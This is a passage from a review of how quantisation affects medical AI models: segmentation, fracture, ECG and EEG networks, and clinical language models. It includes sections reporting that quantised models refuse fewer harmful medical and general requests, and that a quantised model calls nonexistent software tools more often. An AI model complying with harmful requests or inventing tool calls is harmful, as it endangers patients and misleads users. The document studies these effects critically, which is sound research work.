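*Quantization of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, a systematic review of 72 imaging studies, found that most of the evidence concerns INT8 or mixed-precision networks, usually run in PyTorch or TensorFlow on graphics cards or small edge devices. The studies contained little about energy use, cost, links to hospital image archives, or regulatory traceability (records linking the version in use to the version a regulator approved). The review's title calls it a meta-analysis, but its abstract gives no pooled figure for accuracy. Such a figure could mislead, because the effect of INT8 in individual studies ranges from nothing to a loss of almost 30 percentage points.

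### Outlining organs on 3D scans

Qu and colleagues tested their seven INT8 segmentation networks on three collections of scans. They also converted a small and a very large version of an eighth network, STU-Net.

| Test set | Network | Times smaller | Times faster | Mean Dice, FP32 | Mean Dice, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 abdominal CT scans, 13 structures | U-Net | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
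| | TransUNet | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| 50 brain MRI scans, 133 structures | UNesT | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.702 | 0.701 |
| 200 body CT scans, 104 structures | nnU-Net | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.901 | 0.895 |
| | SwinUNETR | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.878 | 0.877 |
| | SegResNet | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| | VISTA3D | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| | STU-Net, 14 million weights | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.837 | 0.835 |
| | STU-Net, 1.4 billion weights | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.869 | 0.866 |

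Seven of the nine networks scored slightly lower after quantisation and none scored higher, so the loss is probably real. The large STU-Net at INT8 still scored well above the small one at FP32, but it took about 12 times as long per input (30.15 milliseconds against 2.59).

Quantisation reduced working memory much less than it reduced file size. Switching from PyTorch to TensorRT cut the U-Net's graphics memory use at FP32 from 6,391 MB to 1,893 MB, and quantising to INT8 in TensorRT cut it only slightly further, to 1,787 MB.

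*EfficientQ* (Zhang and Chung, 2024) presents a quantisation method designed specifically for this kind of task. Qu and colleagues found TensorRT's standard entropy calibration sufficient at INT8.

### Small structures and failed scans

Qu and colleagues concluded in their 2025 preprint that their method "can be safely integrated into clinical workflows", but mean Dice is weak support for this. The average for the body CT scans covers 104 structures, so nnU-Net's loss of 0.006 could come from a slight decline in every structure, or from one structure falling from 0.90 to about 0.28 while the others stayed the same.

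A complete failure on one scan can also have little effect on the mean Dice score. If a network with a mean Dice of 0.90 failed completely on one scan out of 200, the mean would fall by only 0.0045. With 20 scans, the fall would be about 0.045 and easy to notice, but so small a sample may not include a rare failure. Even if none of the 20 scans failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

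*MedPTQ* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, drops the word "safely" and advises checking subtle features that matter for diagnosis separately. It also adds results for each of the 13 abdominal structures. In the U-Net, no structure's Dice score changed by more than 0.003.

The second measure, a surface score, reflects how closely the edge of an outline follows the expert's. For the gallbladder, the U-Net's surface score fell from 0.610 to 0.561, while its Dice score fell only from 0.530 to 0.527. No other structure's surface score changed by more than 0.004, so the gallbladder accounts for nearly all of the fall in the average from 0.634 to 0.630.

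The paper finds no evidence that quantisation reduces accuracy more for small organs than for large ones. This fits the results for the oesophagus, pancreas and adrenal glands, and TransUNet's gallbladder scores barely changed. The U-Net's gallbladder result remains unexplained, and averages over 20 scans can't show whether many outlines got slightly worse or one got much worse. The FP32 network outlined the gallbladder poorly, so a quantised network can closely match its reference model and still not be good enough for clinical use.

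Other segmentation studies report similarly small average losses. The INT8 brain tumour network in *DEX* (2026) had a mean Dice of 81.00%, 0.20 points below FP32. That mean covers three tumour regions, so one could have lost 0.6 points if the other two didn't change. *Quantization Techniques for Resource-Efficient Medical Image Segmentation Across Diverse Modalities* compared PTQ with QAT for a U-Net on seven collections of medical images. PTQ left the F1 scores almost unchanged, and on one collection the score was 0.911 both before and after. QAT took up to 17 hours of training but scored higher than the FP32 network on the harder collections.

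Arafat and Poudel (2025), in *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy*, report that INT8 quantisation lowered Dice by only 0.0006 for a network that outlines cell nuclei, but all their test images were synthetic. When they gave the unquantised network simulated images of stained tissue, without retraining it, Dice fell from 0.99 to 0.41. They measured the effect of INT8 only on the kind of image the network was trained on, so the effect could be quite different on real specimens.

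### Fractures on X-rays

Image classifiers have lost more accuracy. Krishnan and Sundaresan (2026), in *Impact of quantization on various CNN architectures for bone fracture detection*, tested eight networks on X-rays of many body parts. The X-rays came from a public collection of 10,581 images, of which 3,883 remained after they removed exact duplicates. They used 15% of these, about 580 images, for testing. The table shows accuracy for three of the networks. Both quantised versions have 8-bit weights.

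| Network | FP32 | Dynamic activation ranges | Static activation ranges, 8-bit input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.9% | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 79.6% |

With static ranges, EfficientNet-B0 made about 100 more errors, or one extra error for every six images. The version with dynamic ranges had no such increase, so rounding the weights was probably not the cause. The static ranges or the 8-bit input and output are more likely causes.

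The paper nevertheless concludes that quantisation causes "minimal degradation of accuracy". It ranks 32 versions of the networks by a formula that combines diagnostic performance, size and speed. The static INT8 version of EfficientNet-B0 comes ninth, ahead of every version of ResNet-152, which was 98.6% accurate at FP32. This ranking is unsuitable for choosing a diagnostic tool, because a small file can offset many wrong diagnoses in the score.

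*A Case Study of Quantizing Convolutional Neural Networks for Fast Disease Diagnosis* tested breast tumour classifiers on a general-purpose computer, where INT8 quantisation brought little or no speed gain. EfficientNet-B0's time per image fell from 20.4 to 19.9 milliseconds, while MobileNetV2's rose from 10.9 to 16.6. The paper recommends that developers choose the quantisation method for the specific hardware.

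### Heart rhythm

Small networks that classify heart rhythm have lost little accuracy at INT8. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A fully-mapped and energy-efficient FPGA accelerator*, used ten-second recordings from 10,645 patients and tested their network on the 20% of patients excluded from training. Quantisation to 8 bits lowered accuracy from 93.24% to 92.95%, or about six more errors among 2,129 patients, and macro-F1 from 0.923 to 0.921. Both measures fell clearly at 6 and 4 bits.

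*An Edge AI Approach for Low-Power, Real-Time Atrial Fibrillation Detection* describes a network that uses only the intervals between heartbeats. Each of five test rounds used three people whose data was left out of training. With sequences of 100 intervals, accuracy was 98.0% at both FP32 and INT8, while sensitivity fell from 97.6% to 97.4%.

But the network's test loss more than doubled, from 0.081 to 0.177. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The geometric mean of p therefore fell from 92% to 84%, though a few very confident wrong answers could produce the same rise in loss. The paper treats the increase as unimportant because the classifications hardly changed, but it would matter if doctors saw the probabilities or the device used them to decide when to ask for a review.

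### Larger networks for heart and brain signals

INT8 reduced the performance of two larger networks far more, both of them pretrained on large collections of recordings. *PanLUNA* (Zelic, Tegon and colleagues, 2026) presents a network with 5.4 million weights for ECG, EEG (electrical activity of the brain) and optical pulse signals. The table shows its AUROC on five ECG tasks, with 8-bit activations in all the quantised versions.

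| Task | FP32 | 8-bit weights, PTQ | 4-bit weights, PTQ | 8-bit weights, QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad diagnosis | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.589 | 0.901 |
| Detailed diagnosis | 0.888 | 0.788 | 0.672 | 0.878 |
| Shape of the ECG wave | 0.833 | 0.722 | 0.553 | 0.801 |
| Rhythm | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.653 | 0.962 |
| Diagnosis, second collection | 0.951 | 0.874 | 0.626 | 0.951 |

Zelic and colleagues describe the 8-bit PTQ results as roughly 85% to 95% of FP32 performance. This understates the loss, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. On wave shape, the quantised network kept only two thirds of the FP32 network's margin above 0.5.

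Wave shape was also the task on which QAT recovered least. Zelic and colleagues suggest that small features of the wave, such as a slightly raised or lowered segment, are easier to disturb than the overall rhythm. *ArrythML* (2026), which examines a quantised heartbeat monitor's results on each recording, also reports trouble with subtle wave shapes. Such features can be clinically important, since a raised segment can be a sign of a heart attack.

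The largest loss was in sleep staging, which assigns each 30 seconds of sleep to one of five stages. Balanced accuracy, the average sensitivity across the stages, fell from 0.717 to 0.422 with 8-bit post-training quantisation. Random guessing would give 0.2. With quantisation-aware training, balanced accuracy was 0.735.

*FEMBA on the Edge* (2026) traces a similar failure to the activations. Its network classifies EEG recordings as normal or abnormal.

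| Weights | Activations | Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | FP32 | none | 81.8% | 0.89 |
| 8-bit | FP32 | PTQ | 81.6% | 0.88 |
| 4-bit | FP32 | PTQ | 80.9% | 0.88 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | PTQ | 55.9% | 0.77 |
| 4-bit | 8-bit | PTQ | 55.8% | 0.71 |
| 8-bit | 8-bit | QAT | 81.0% | 0.88 |

The developers tried calibration sets containing 5% to 20% of the training data, balanced the two classes and applied bias correction, but none of this helped. They blame very large activation outliers, which are common in Mamba, the type of network they used.

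The 8-bit PTQ result had an AUROC of 0.77, which is well above chance, although the paper compares it to random guessing. The scores still separated many abnormal recordings from normal ones, but a large share of the scores had probably moved to the wrong side of the threshold. A new threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

### Why INT8 results differ

Static activation ranges probably cause many of the large losses. An ECG classifier in *Hybrid and advanced convolution techniques* reached about 98.5% accuracy with dynamic quantisation and about 92.0% with full INT8. *Reducing the Complexity of Deep Learning Models for EEG Analysis* (2026) reports a severe decline with static quantisation, although its static and dynamic versions quantised different types of layer. *Finetuning and Quantization of EEG-Based Foundational BioSignal Models* (2025) found a much smaller difference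 for blood pressure estimation. Dynamic INT8 reduced R², the share of variation the model explains, from 0.9479 to 0.9476, and static INT8 did slightly worse.

Static ranges can also work well, as they did for the 3D segmentation networks. Two of those networks, SwinUNETR and UNesT, contain transformer layers and lost almost no accuracy, so transformer layers alone don't explain PanLUNA's losses. The conversion software may also matter, because TensorRT leaves some layers unquantised.

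Quantisation-aware training (QAT) helped both larger networks, but it doesn't always prevent a loss in performance. In *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (2025), a network for a wearable heart patch scored 97.5% in floating point and 90.6% after 8-bit QAT.

Quantising only the weights can still work below 8 bits. The small heartbeat classifier in *Time-Series Analysis on Edge-AI Hardware for Healthcare Monitoring* (2025) was 97.5% accurate at FP32, 96.2% with 4-bit weights and 91.8% with 3-bit weights. The EEG network lost about one point with 4-bit weights. PanLUNA's 4-bit results were much worse, but its activations were also quantised, and quantising them had already caused losses with 8-bit weights.

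### Failures these tests could have missed

The next table compares the main results. All are for PTQ, and "8/8" means 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

| Study and task | Bits | Test data | Result before and after | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, abdominal CT (U-Net) | 8/8 | 20 scans | Dice 0.822 → 0.822 | By organ |
| Qu and colleagues, body CT (nnU-Net) | 8/8 | 200 scans | Dice 0.901 → 0.895 | Mean only |
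| Krishnan and Sundaresan, fractures (EfficientNet-B0) | 8/8 | About 580 X-rays | Accuracy 96.4% → 79.6% | Overall accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues, heart rhythm | 8/8 | 2,129 patients | Accuracy 93.2% → 93.0% | By rhythm |
| *An Edge AI Approach for Low-Power, Real-Time Atrial Fibrillation Detection* | 8/8 | 15 people | Accuracy 98.0% → 98.0% | By class |
| Zelic and colleagues, ECG wave shape | 4/8 | Part of a set of 7,849 patients | AUROC 0.833 → 0.553 | Mean only |
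| Zelic and colleagues, sleep stages | 8/8 | Part of a set of 151 patients | Balanced accuracy 0.717 → 0.422 | Averages only |
| *FEMBA on the Edge*, abnormal EEG | 4/FP32 | Part of a set of 2,329 patients | Accuracy 81.8% → 80.9% | Overall scores |

These tests could detect a general collapse in performance, and several did. Where INT8 preserved average performance, they could easily have missed a loss confined to a few patients. Liu and colleagues, for example, merged 11 heart rhythms into four classes with more than 2,000 patients each. If the quantised network had stopped recognising one of the rarer rhythms, the result for the merged class containing it might hardly have changed.

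These tests could also have missed clipping on unusual inputs. None of the rows includes a test at an outside hospital, so the test patients probably resembled those in the calibration data. Liu and colleagues set each layer's range from its largest output across "the whole dataset". If that included the test patients, all their activations would have fallen within the range, and the test could not have revealed clipping that might occur with a new patient.

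The number of people in a test also limits what it can detect. The 15 people in the atrial fibrillation study supplied many heartbeat sequences, but one person's sequences resemble each other. An unusual heart rhythm that affects one person in 50 would probably be missing from the test.

*A TinyMLOps Pipeline for Coarse-Grained Plant Disease Classification in Precision Agriculture* used a stronger design, though outside medicine. It quantised each of five networks 30 times, with a different random calibration set each time, and compared the FP32 and INT8 answers image by image. In all five networks, FP32 alone was right on more images, on average, than INT8 alone. The two versions disagreed less often in the larger networks. A medical team that has both versions of a model could run the same comparison on its existing test set.

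## Measured effects in medical language models

In the imaging and signal studies, the largest INT8 losses came from networks with quantised activations. Most tests of medical language models quantise only the weights, which avoids clipping the activations. But language models are harder to score, because a program has to extract the answer from the text they generate. If quantisation changes how a model words its answers, its score can fall even if the answers are as accurate as before.

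### Five small models at three precisions

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, a size that suits a single graphics card with 16 to 24 GB of memory. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are general-purpose models, while BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and Med42-8B had extra training on medical text. The researchers compared the FP16 originals with INT8 and INT4 versions they made with GPTQ and calibrated on 128 samples of general text.

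Three of the five benchmarks have fixed answers. MedQA has 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the MedMCQA sample has 1,000 questions from Indian entrance exams. Every question in both sets has four options. Med-HALT has 1,000 yes/no items on whether an answer is correct or made up, with 500 of each. The table gives accuracy in per cent at FP16, INT8 and INT4.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Med-HALT |
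|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 / 53.3 / 53.1 | 17.8 / 17.6 / 15.8 | 52.9 / 53.0 / 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 / 59.6 / 58.9 | 29.7 / 29.9 / 29.2 | 61.3 / 61.3 / 61.3 |
| Med42-8B | 61.0 / 61.2 / 56.9 | 27.2 / 27.9 / 26.0 | 65.9 / 65.8 / 63.4 |
| BioMistral-7B | 41.0 / 41.3 / 41.3 | 21.3 / 20.9 / 17.1 | 51.5 / 51.1 / 51.8 |
| Meditron-7B | 27.7 / 27.7 / 27.7 | 59.0 / 58.7 / 59.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 |
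| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The paper reports that, relative to FP16, INT8 lowered scores on these tests by at most 1.9%, while INT4 lowered BioMistral's MedMCQA score by 19.7%. Out of 1,000 questions, BioMistral answered 4 fewer correctly at INT8 and 42 fewer at INT4.

### Scores no better than guessing

BioMistral's drop in accuracy on MedMCQA at INT4 is probably not chance, since it is about 2.4 standard errors even if we treat the two scores as independent. But we can learn little from it about medical knowledge, because the FP16 model already scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama scored 17.8%, more than five standard errors below that level. Scores this low suggest that the software misread many answers, or that the models favoured letters that were rarely correct.

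Meditron scored exactly 50% on a balanced yes/no test at all three precisions, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer to every item. Its MedQA score was also identical at all three precisions and close to chance, yet it scored 59% on MedMCQA, about twice Qwen's score. One possible explanation is that Meditron nearly always chose the same letter, and that this letter was the correct answer to most of the 1,000 MedMCQA questions. Counting the letters in the answer key and in the models' answers would show whether this happened. If Meditron did ignore the questions, its scores are not evidence that it resists quantisation.

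This undermines two of the paper's conclusions. The first is that INT4 reduces accuracy more on MedMCQA, a test of broad knowledge, than on MedQA in four of five models. Of those four, Meditron lost nothing on either test, and Llama and BioMistral had below-chance scores. The fourth, Qwen, lost 5 questions on MedMCQA and about 9 on the longer MedQA. The second conclusion is that INT4 mostly preserves the ability to detect made-up answers, but only Qwen and Med42 did clearly better than guessing on that test, and Med42 lost 2.5 points.

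The MedQA results are more informative, because four of the models scored well above chance. At INT8, no score changed by more than 0.3 points. At INT4, the scores for Llama, Qwen and BioMistral changed by no more than 0.7 points, but Med42 lost 4.1 points, or about 52 questions. Med42's loss supports the paper's claim that medical training doesn't protect a model from quantisation, although the paper bases that claim mainly on BioMistral.

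### Models that graded their own answers

HealthBench, the fourth benchmark, tests open-ended replies in health conversations against criteria written by doctors. Twagirayezu and Mitra used 150 conversations, 19 of which involved emergencies. They tested only the three models that follow instructions well enough to hold a conversation. Each model graded its own replies against the criteria.

| Model | All 150 items, FP16 / INT8 / INT4 | 19 emergency items, FP16 / INT8 / INT4 |
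|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.494 / 0.477 / 0.380 | 0.471 / 0.456 / 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.236 / 0.230 / 0.229 | 0.289 / 0.262 / 0.212 |
| Med42-8B | 0.300 / 0.303 / 0.328 | 0.302 / 0.297 / 0.297 |

Llama's score fell by 23.0% at INT4, which is unlikely to be chance. However, each model graded its own replies, so quantisation changed both the replies and the grader. The INT4 model may have written worse replies or judged similar replies more harshly. The paper attributes Med42's 9.3% gain to a probable effect of self-grading, but the same doubt applies to Llama's loss. Grading every reply with one fixed model would separate the two effects, as the paper recommends for future work.

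Qwen's score on the 19 emergency items fell by 9.4% at INT8 and 26.8% at INT4. The INT8 loss is equivalent to about half an item going from full marks to zero, and the INT4 loss to about one and a half items. The 95% interval for the FP16 score alone runs from 0.09 to 0.49. The result is therefore weak evidence that quantisation harms emergency advice, as the paper states for INT4.

The study is equally weak evidence that INT8 is safe. The paper's abstract calls INT8 "universally safe" and gives 1.9% as the largest loss, but the results include losses of 3.5% and 2.6% on HealthBench as well as the 9.4%. The 1.9% limit holds only for the tests with fixed answers. An emergency test with 19 self-graded items could also easily miss a serious loss. The study does show that GPTQ at INT8 hardly changes scores on exam questions in models of this size.

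### Refusing harmful medical requests

MedSafetyBench contains requests that a doctor should refuse because they breach medical ethics. Twagirayezu and Mitra used 450 of them and identified refusals with software that searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. Qwen refused 37.3% of the requests at FP16 and 30.7% at INT4, a drop of about 30 requests. They conclude that the INT4 model complies with about one in six of the requests that the original refused. However, the drop is a net figure, so more replies may have changed in each direction.

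The drop in refusals is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but the software may have missed refusals with unusual wording. Qwen lost almost nothing on MedQA, so it is a reasonable example of a model that keeps its exam score while refusing less. One model is not enough to show that exam accuracy and refusal rate are independent in general.

Among the other models, Meditron's refusals fell from 10.2% to 7.3% (about 13 requests), Med42's fell by roughly 5% of their original rate, and Llama's rose by 5.6%. Refusal rates differed much more between models than between the original and quantised versions of any one model, ranging from 10.2% to 74.9% at FP16. A hospital that cares about refusals should therefore choose the model first and then check its quantised version.

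### Calibrating on medical questions

Twagirayezu and Mitra also tried to repair the INT4 models, first by replacing the general calibration text with 128 MedQA training questions. The table gives accuracy for the FP16 model and for the INT4 model with each calibration set.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 / 53.1 / 26.9 | 17.8 / 15.8 / 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 / 58.9 / 59.4 | 29.7 / 29.2 / 30.6 |
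| Med42-8B | 61.0 / 56.9 / 26.6 | 27.2 / 26.0 / 56.1 |
| BioMistral-7B | 41.0 / 41.3 / 39.1 | 21.3 / 17.1 / 23.5 |
| Meditron-7B | 27.7 / 27.7 / 27.8 | 59.0 / 59.0 / 52.7 |

Medical calibration cut Llama's MedQA score by 49.6%, to almost the level of guessing. Med42's MedQA score collapsed too, while its MedMCQA score doubled.

A change in medical knowledge is unlikely to explain this. GPTQ uses the calibration questions only to choose rounded weights close to the originals, so a model could hardly learn enough medicine from 128 questions to double its score. A gain or loss of medical knowledge should also move both exam scores in the same direction. Med42's new scores, 26.6% and 56.1%, are close to Meditron's 27.7% and 59.0%, so perhaps Med42 had also started to give the same letter most of the time.

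The second attempt used QLoRA, which keeps the 4-bit weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights at higher precision. The researchers trained each INT4 model on 1,000 MedQA questions. Llama's MedMCQA score rose to 36.0%, twice its FP16 score, although the training questions came from MedQA. On MedQA, Med42's score fell to 45.2%, and none of the five models beat its FP16 score. Training on MedQA questions shouldn't lower a model's MedQA score, so the training or the way the software read the answers may have been faulty.

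The paper attributes the pattern to a structural effect of adapting quantised models to narrow data, but answer format seems a simpler explanation. Researchers could check this by reading the raw answers, or by shuffling the options and seeing whether the models keep choosing the same content or the same letter.

Medical calibration worked better in *Density-Aware Calibration for Resource-Efficient Medical Vision-Language Models* (Dam, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which quantised a model with 4 billion weights that answers questions about endoscopy images. On 15,955 test questions, the BF16 model had a METEOR score of 0.704, which reflects how closely the wording of its answers matched reference answers. With 4-bit GPTQ, the score was 0.655 after calibration on everyday photographs, 0.663 after calibration on randomly chosen endoscopy images, and 0.665 after calibration on endoscopy images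 chosen as typical.

The choice of calibration data mattered more for MASQuant, which quantises activations (to 8 bits) as well as weights. It scored 0.567 when calibrated with everyday photographs and 0.623 with the selected endoscopy images. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences between ways of choosing medical images may be noise. But nothing in the study suggests that medical calibration is harmful in itself, which makes a fault in the Llama and Med42 experiment more likely.

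### Larger models, and an unexpected failure at 8 bits

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, reached the more favourable conclusion that quantisation preserves performance. They tested 12 models, many of them with about 70 billion weights, on eight collections of biomedical text. The tasks were finding the names of diseases and chemicals, identifying relations between them, sorting documents by topic and answering questions. Their conclusion mostly holds at 4 bits, where the average scores of four general-purpose models, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.003 to 0.013 depending on the type of task. Memory use for Llama-3.3-70B fell from about 133 GB to about 40 GB.

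At 8 bits, however, the same model did far worse. The table shows accuracy on MedQA.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.2% | 55.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 70.9% | 70.4% |
| Phi-4 | 64.8% | 64.0% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-67B | 44.1% | 44.5% | 41.6% |

The journal version, *Quantized large language models in biomedical natural language processing* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), draws a more cautious conclusion from these figures than the preprint did, and advises testing each combination of model, task and software. It also reports that two medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and a 70-billion-weight version of Med42, sometimes repeated themselves or wrote nonsense at 8 bits, so part of their drop in performance came from answers that the software couldn't read. In the general-purpose models, 11.3% of answers were already unreadable without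 quantisation, compared with 13.9% at 8 bits and 12.0% at 4 bits.

The same failure occurred when models answered questions about Finnish hospital records. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had had breast cancer screening or treatment. A typical question was whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery. The table shows accuracy for seven of the models.

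| Model | BF16 | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1% | 91.5% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 72.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.9% | 61.4% | 84.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.8% | 11.2% | 81.3% |

The first four models follow the usual pattern. They lose almost no accuracy at 8 bits, and the two smallest lose more at 4 bits. The three Llama models with 70 billion weights show the reverse, losing more at 8 bits than at 4. At 8 bits, R1-Distill-Llama-70B did much worse than a simple program that got 45.4% of answers right by searching each record for the answer options.

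*The Uniqueness of LLaMA3-70B Series with Per-Channel Quantization* (Qin, 2024) offers a likely reason. The first layers of Llama-3-70B contain a few weights as large as 93, while the largest weight in the matching layer of the 8-billion-weight version is about 0.05. If a weight of 93 shares an 8-bit scale with ordinary weights, the step between representable values is 93 / 127 = 0.73, so the ordinary weights all round to zero. Models fine-tuned from Llama-3-70B have the same problem. Using finer scales for 15 of the model's 560 layers restored its accuracy.

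Zhan's and Saukkoriipi's teams both used the bitsandbytes quantisation library. Its 4-bit method gives each small block of weights its own scale, while its 8-bit method, LLM.int8(), protects channels with large activations but not those with large weights. This would explain why 4-bit quantisation did less damage than 8-bit. The explanation fits the pattern of failures well, but it is an inference because Qin didn't test this library.

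Kurtić and colleagues lost little accuracy with a carefully tuned INT8 version of Llama-3.1-70B, so the 8-bit format itself does not explain these failures. But the failures do show that INT8 cannot be assumed safe for every model and method. Twagirayezu and Mitra couldn't have seen the problem, because they tested only small models and gave each group of 128 weights its own scale.

### Extraction, summaries and drug doses

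Smaller models can do badly on clinical tasks at 4 bits. The emergency triage model in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* was much less accurate at 4 bits and made more serious mistakes. Its weighted kappa, an agreement score that penalises errors more the further they are from the correct urgency level, fell from 0.90 to 0.73.

The evidence on pathology reports is less clear. *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* ran three 4-bit models on a laptop and found that, without special prompts, they performed substantially worse than the 16-bit models it had tested first. But the 4-bit models seem to have been different or smaller ones, so quantisation may not be the main cause.

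A score also doesn't measure how serious each error is. In the Finnish study, an oncologist reviewed the wrong answers from the BF16 version of Llama-3.1-70B and judged 48 of them clinically significant, about 2.9% of all its answers. The 4-bit version gave about 53 more wrong answers in total, but the oncologist didn't review those, so they could be harmless or serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

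There is more evidence that quantised models are used to summarise clinical notes than there is about how quantisation affects the summaries. *Using large language models to automate summarization of CT simulation orders* describes a radiotherapy system that runs a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits, the weights alone would need 810 GB. Without a comparison with the 16-bit model, good summaries show that the 4-bit model can do the task, but not whether it leaves out more than the 16-bit model would.

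Direct evidence on drug dosing is even scarcer. Twagirayezu and Mitra labelled the pharmacology and anaesthesia questions in MedMCQA as medication safety but report only the overall score. The nearest evidence comes from mathematics. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) examined problems that models solved at full precision but got wrong after quantisation. Errors of method or arithmetic made up a larger share of these failures than of the full-precision models' own errors. The study counted only the first error in each solution, so it could miss later ones. In dosing, a model can state the correct rule, such as 15 mg per kg, and still miscalculate the 180 mg dose for a 12 kg child. Multiple-choice exams test this kind of arithmetic only occasionally.

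### Images, explanations and confidence

In some of the examples that Dam and colleagues give, the quantised model, which had a lower METEOR score, denied a polyp that was visible in the image and that the BF16 model had reported. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. In *Error‐Tolerant Multimodal Vision‐Language Models for Endodontic Triaging*, Titu, Pavel and colleagues report a better result for dental images. Their quantised model used 87.5% less memory, and its diagnostic accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the original. The two studies used different models and measures, and an accuracy score can miss changes in the wording of a finding.

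Quantisation can also change a model's explanation without changing its answer. Kim, Kim and Goebel (2026), in *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence*, quantised the weights, activations and KV cache of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to 4 bits. The models answered medical questions and explained their choices. In one case, a patient with pancreatic cancer had nerve pain that morphine didn't relieve. Both the unquantised and quantised versions chose the right treatment, but the quantised one added that the patient's morphine and laxative might have contributed to the nerve pain, which nothing in the case supported.

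Kim and colleagues traced part of the problem to the quantisation method, OSTQuant, which is designed to keep the model's next-word probabilities close to the original. In their test, general words made up 75% of the explanations but 83% of the difference that the method is meant to reduce, while clinical terms made up 22% of the words and only 16% of the difference. The method is therefore optimised mostly for ordinary language. Their own version gives extra weight to phrases that support the answer, and it kept explanations closer to those of the original model. They measured support by how much a phrase raised the model's preference for its answer, so a supporting phrase may still be medically wrong.

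Quantisation can also make a model's confidence scores less reliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), 4-bit AWQ lowered the AUROC of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model's confidence scores from 98.1% to 93.5% and raised its expected calibration error from 0.15 to 0.26.

*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) tested whether models change their diagnosis when someone rewords the question. In eight models of 7 to 8 billion weights, 4-bit quantisation made little difference to their sensitivity to rewording on most measures.

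### Languages other than English

The Finnish study shows that 4-bit models can handle records in a less common language. A 70-billion-weight model adapted to Finnish scored 90.6% at BF16 and 90.9% at 4 bits. At 8 bits its score collapsed to 6.8%, and other large Llama models also collapsed at that precision. The study did not include the same questions in English, so it can't show whether quantisation does more harm in Finnish.

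Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested general rather than medical requests and found that quantisation weakened safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. A hospital that works in another language should therefore not rely on refusal tests in English.

They also report that quantisation consistently makes models less fair, but their results are mixed. On one test of stereotyping, all five quantised versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored better than the original. The proposed remedy keeps the weights that matter most for safety and fairness at 16 bits and quantises the rest to 4.

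### Refusals and reliability in general models

Two larger studies looked at refusals outside medicine. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested PTQ and QAT methods at 4 and 8 bits. According to Twagirayezu and Mitra's summary, both kinds of method made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and QAT was generally worse. The methods tested included QLoRA, which Twagirayezu and Mitra used to recover exam scores, but they don't report whether their repaired models still refused harmful medical requests.

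Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) compared 66 quantised versions of four models in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods*. Twagirayezu and Mitra report that no method in the study was consistently the safest, and that tests a model answers from memory understated the damage. Al Hakim and colleagues add that the larger models behaved more consistently across methods than the smaller ones. They also cite work in which moderate quantisation made models harder to trick into harmful answers, so it isn't settled whether post-training quantisation makes models more or less safe.

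A model's score can also stay stable after quantisation while the model becomes less reliable at using other software. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested a 31-billion-weight Gemma model on telecom customer service tasks, in which it had to call software tools by name. The BF16 version called nonexistent tools 649 times, and the INT4 version 1,646 times. In all but three cases, the INT4 version used a name that the BF16 version had also made up. For this model, the original's errors were a good guide to which errors quantisation would make more common, but not to how often they would occur.

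## Testing a quantised model before clinical use

Small tests, such as the one with 19 emergency conversations, often find no significant difference between two models only because they include too few cases. A developer who wants to replace a validated model therefore needs a result that rules out any loss in performance large enough to matter to patients.

### "No difference found" and "no important loss"

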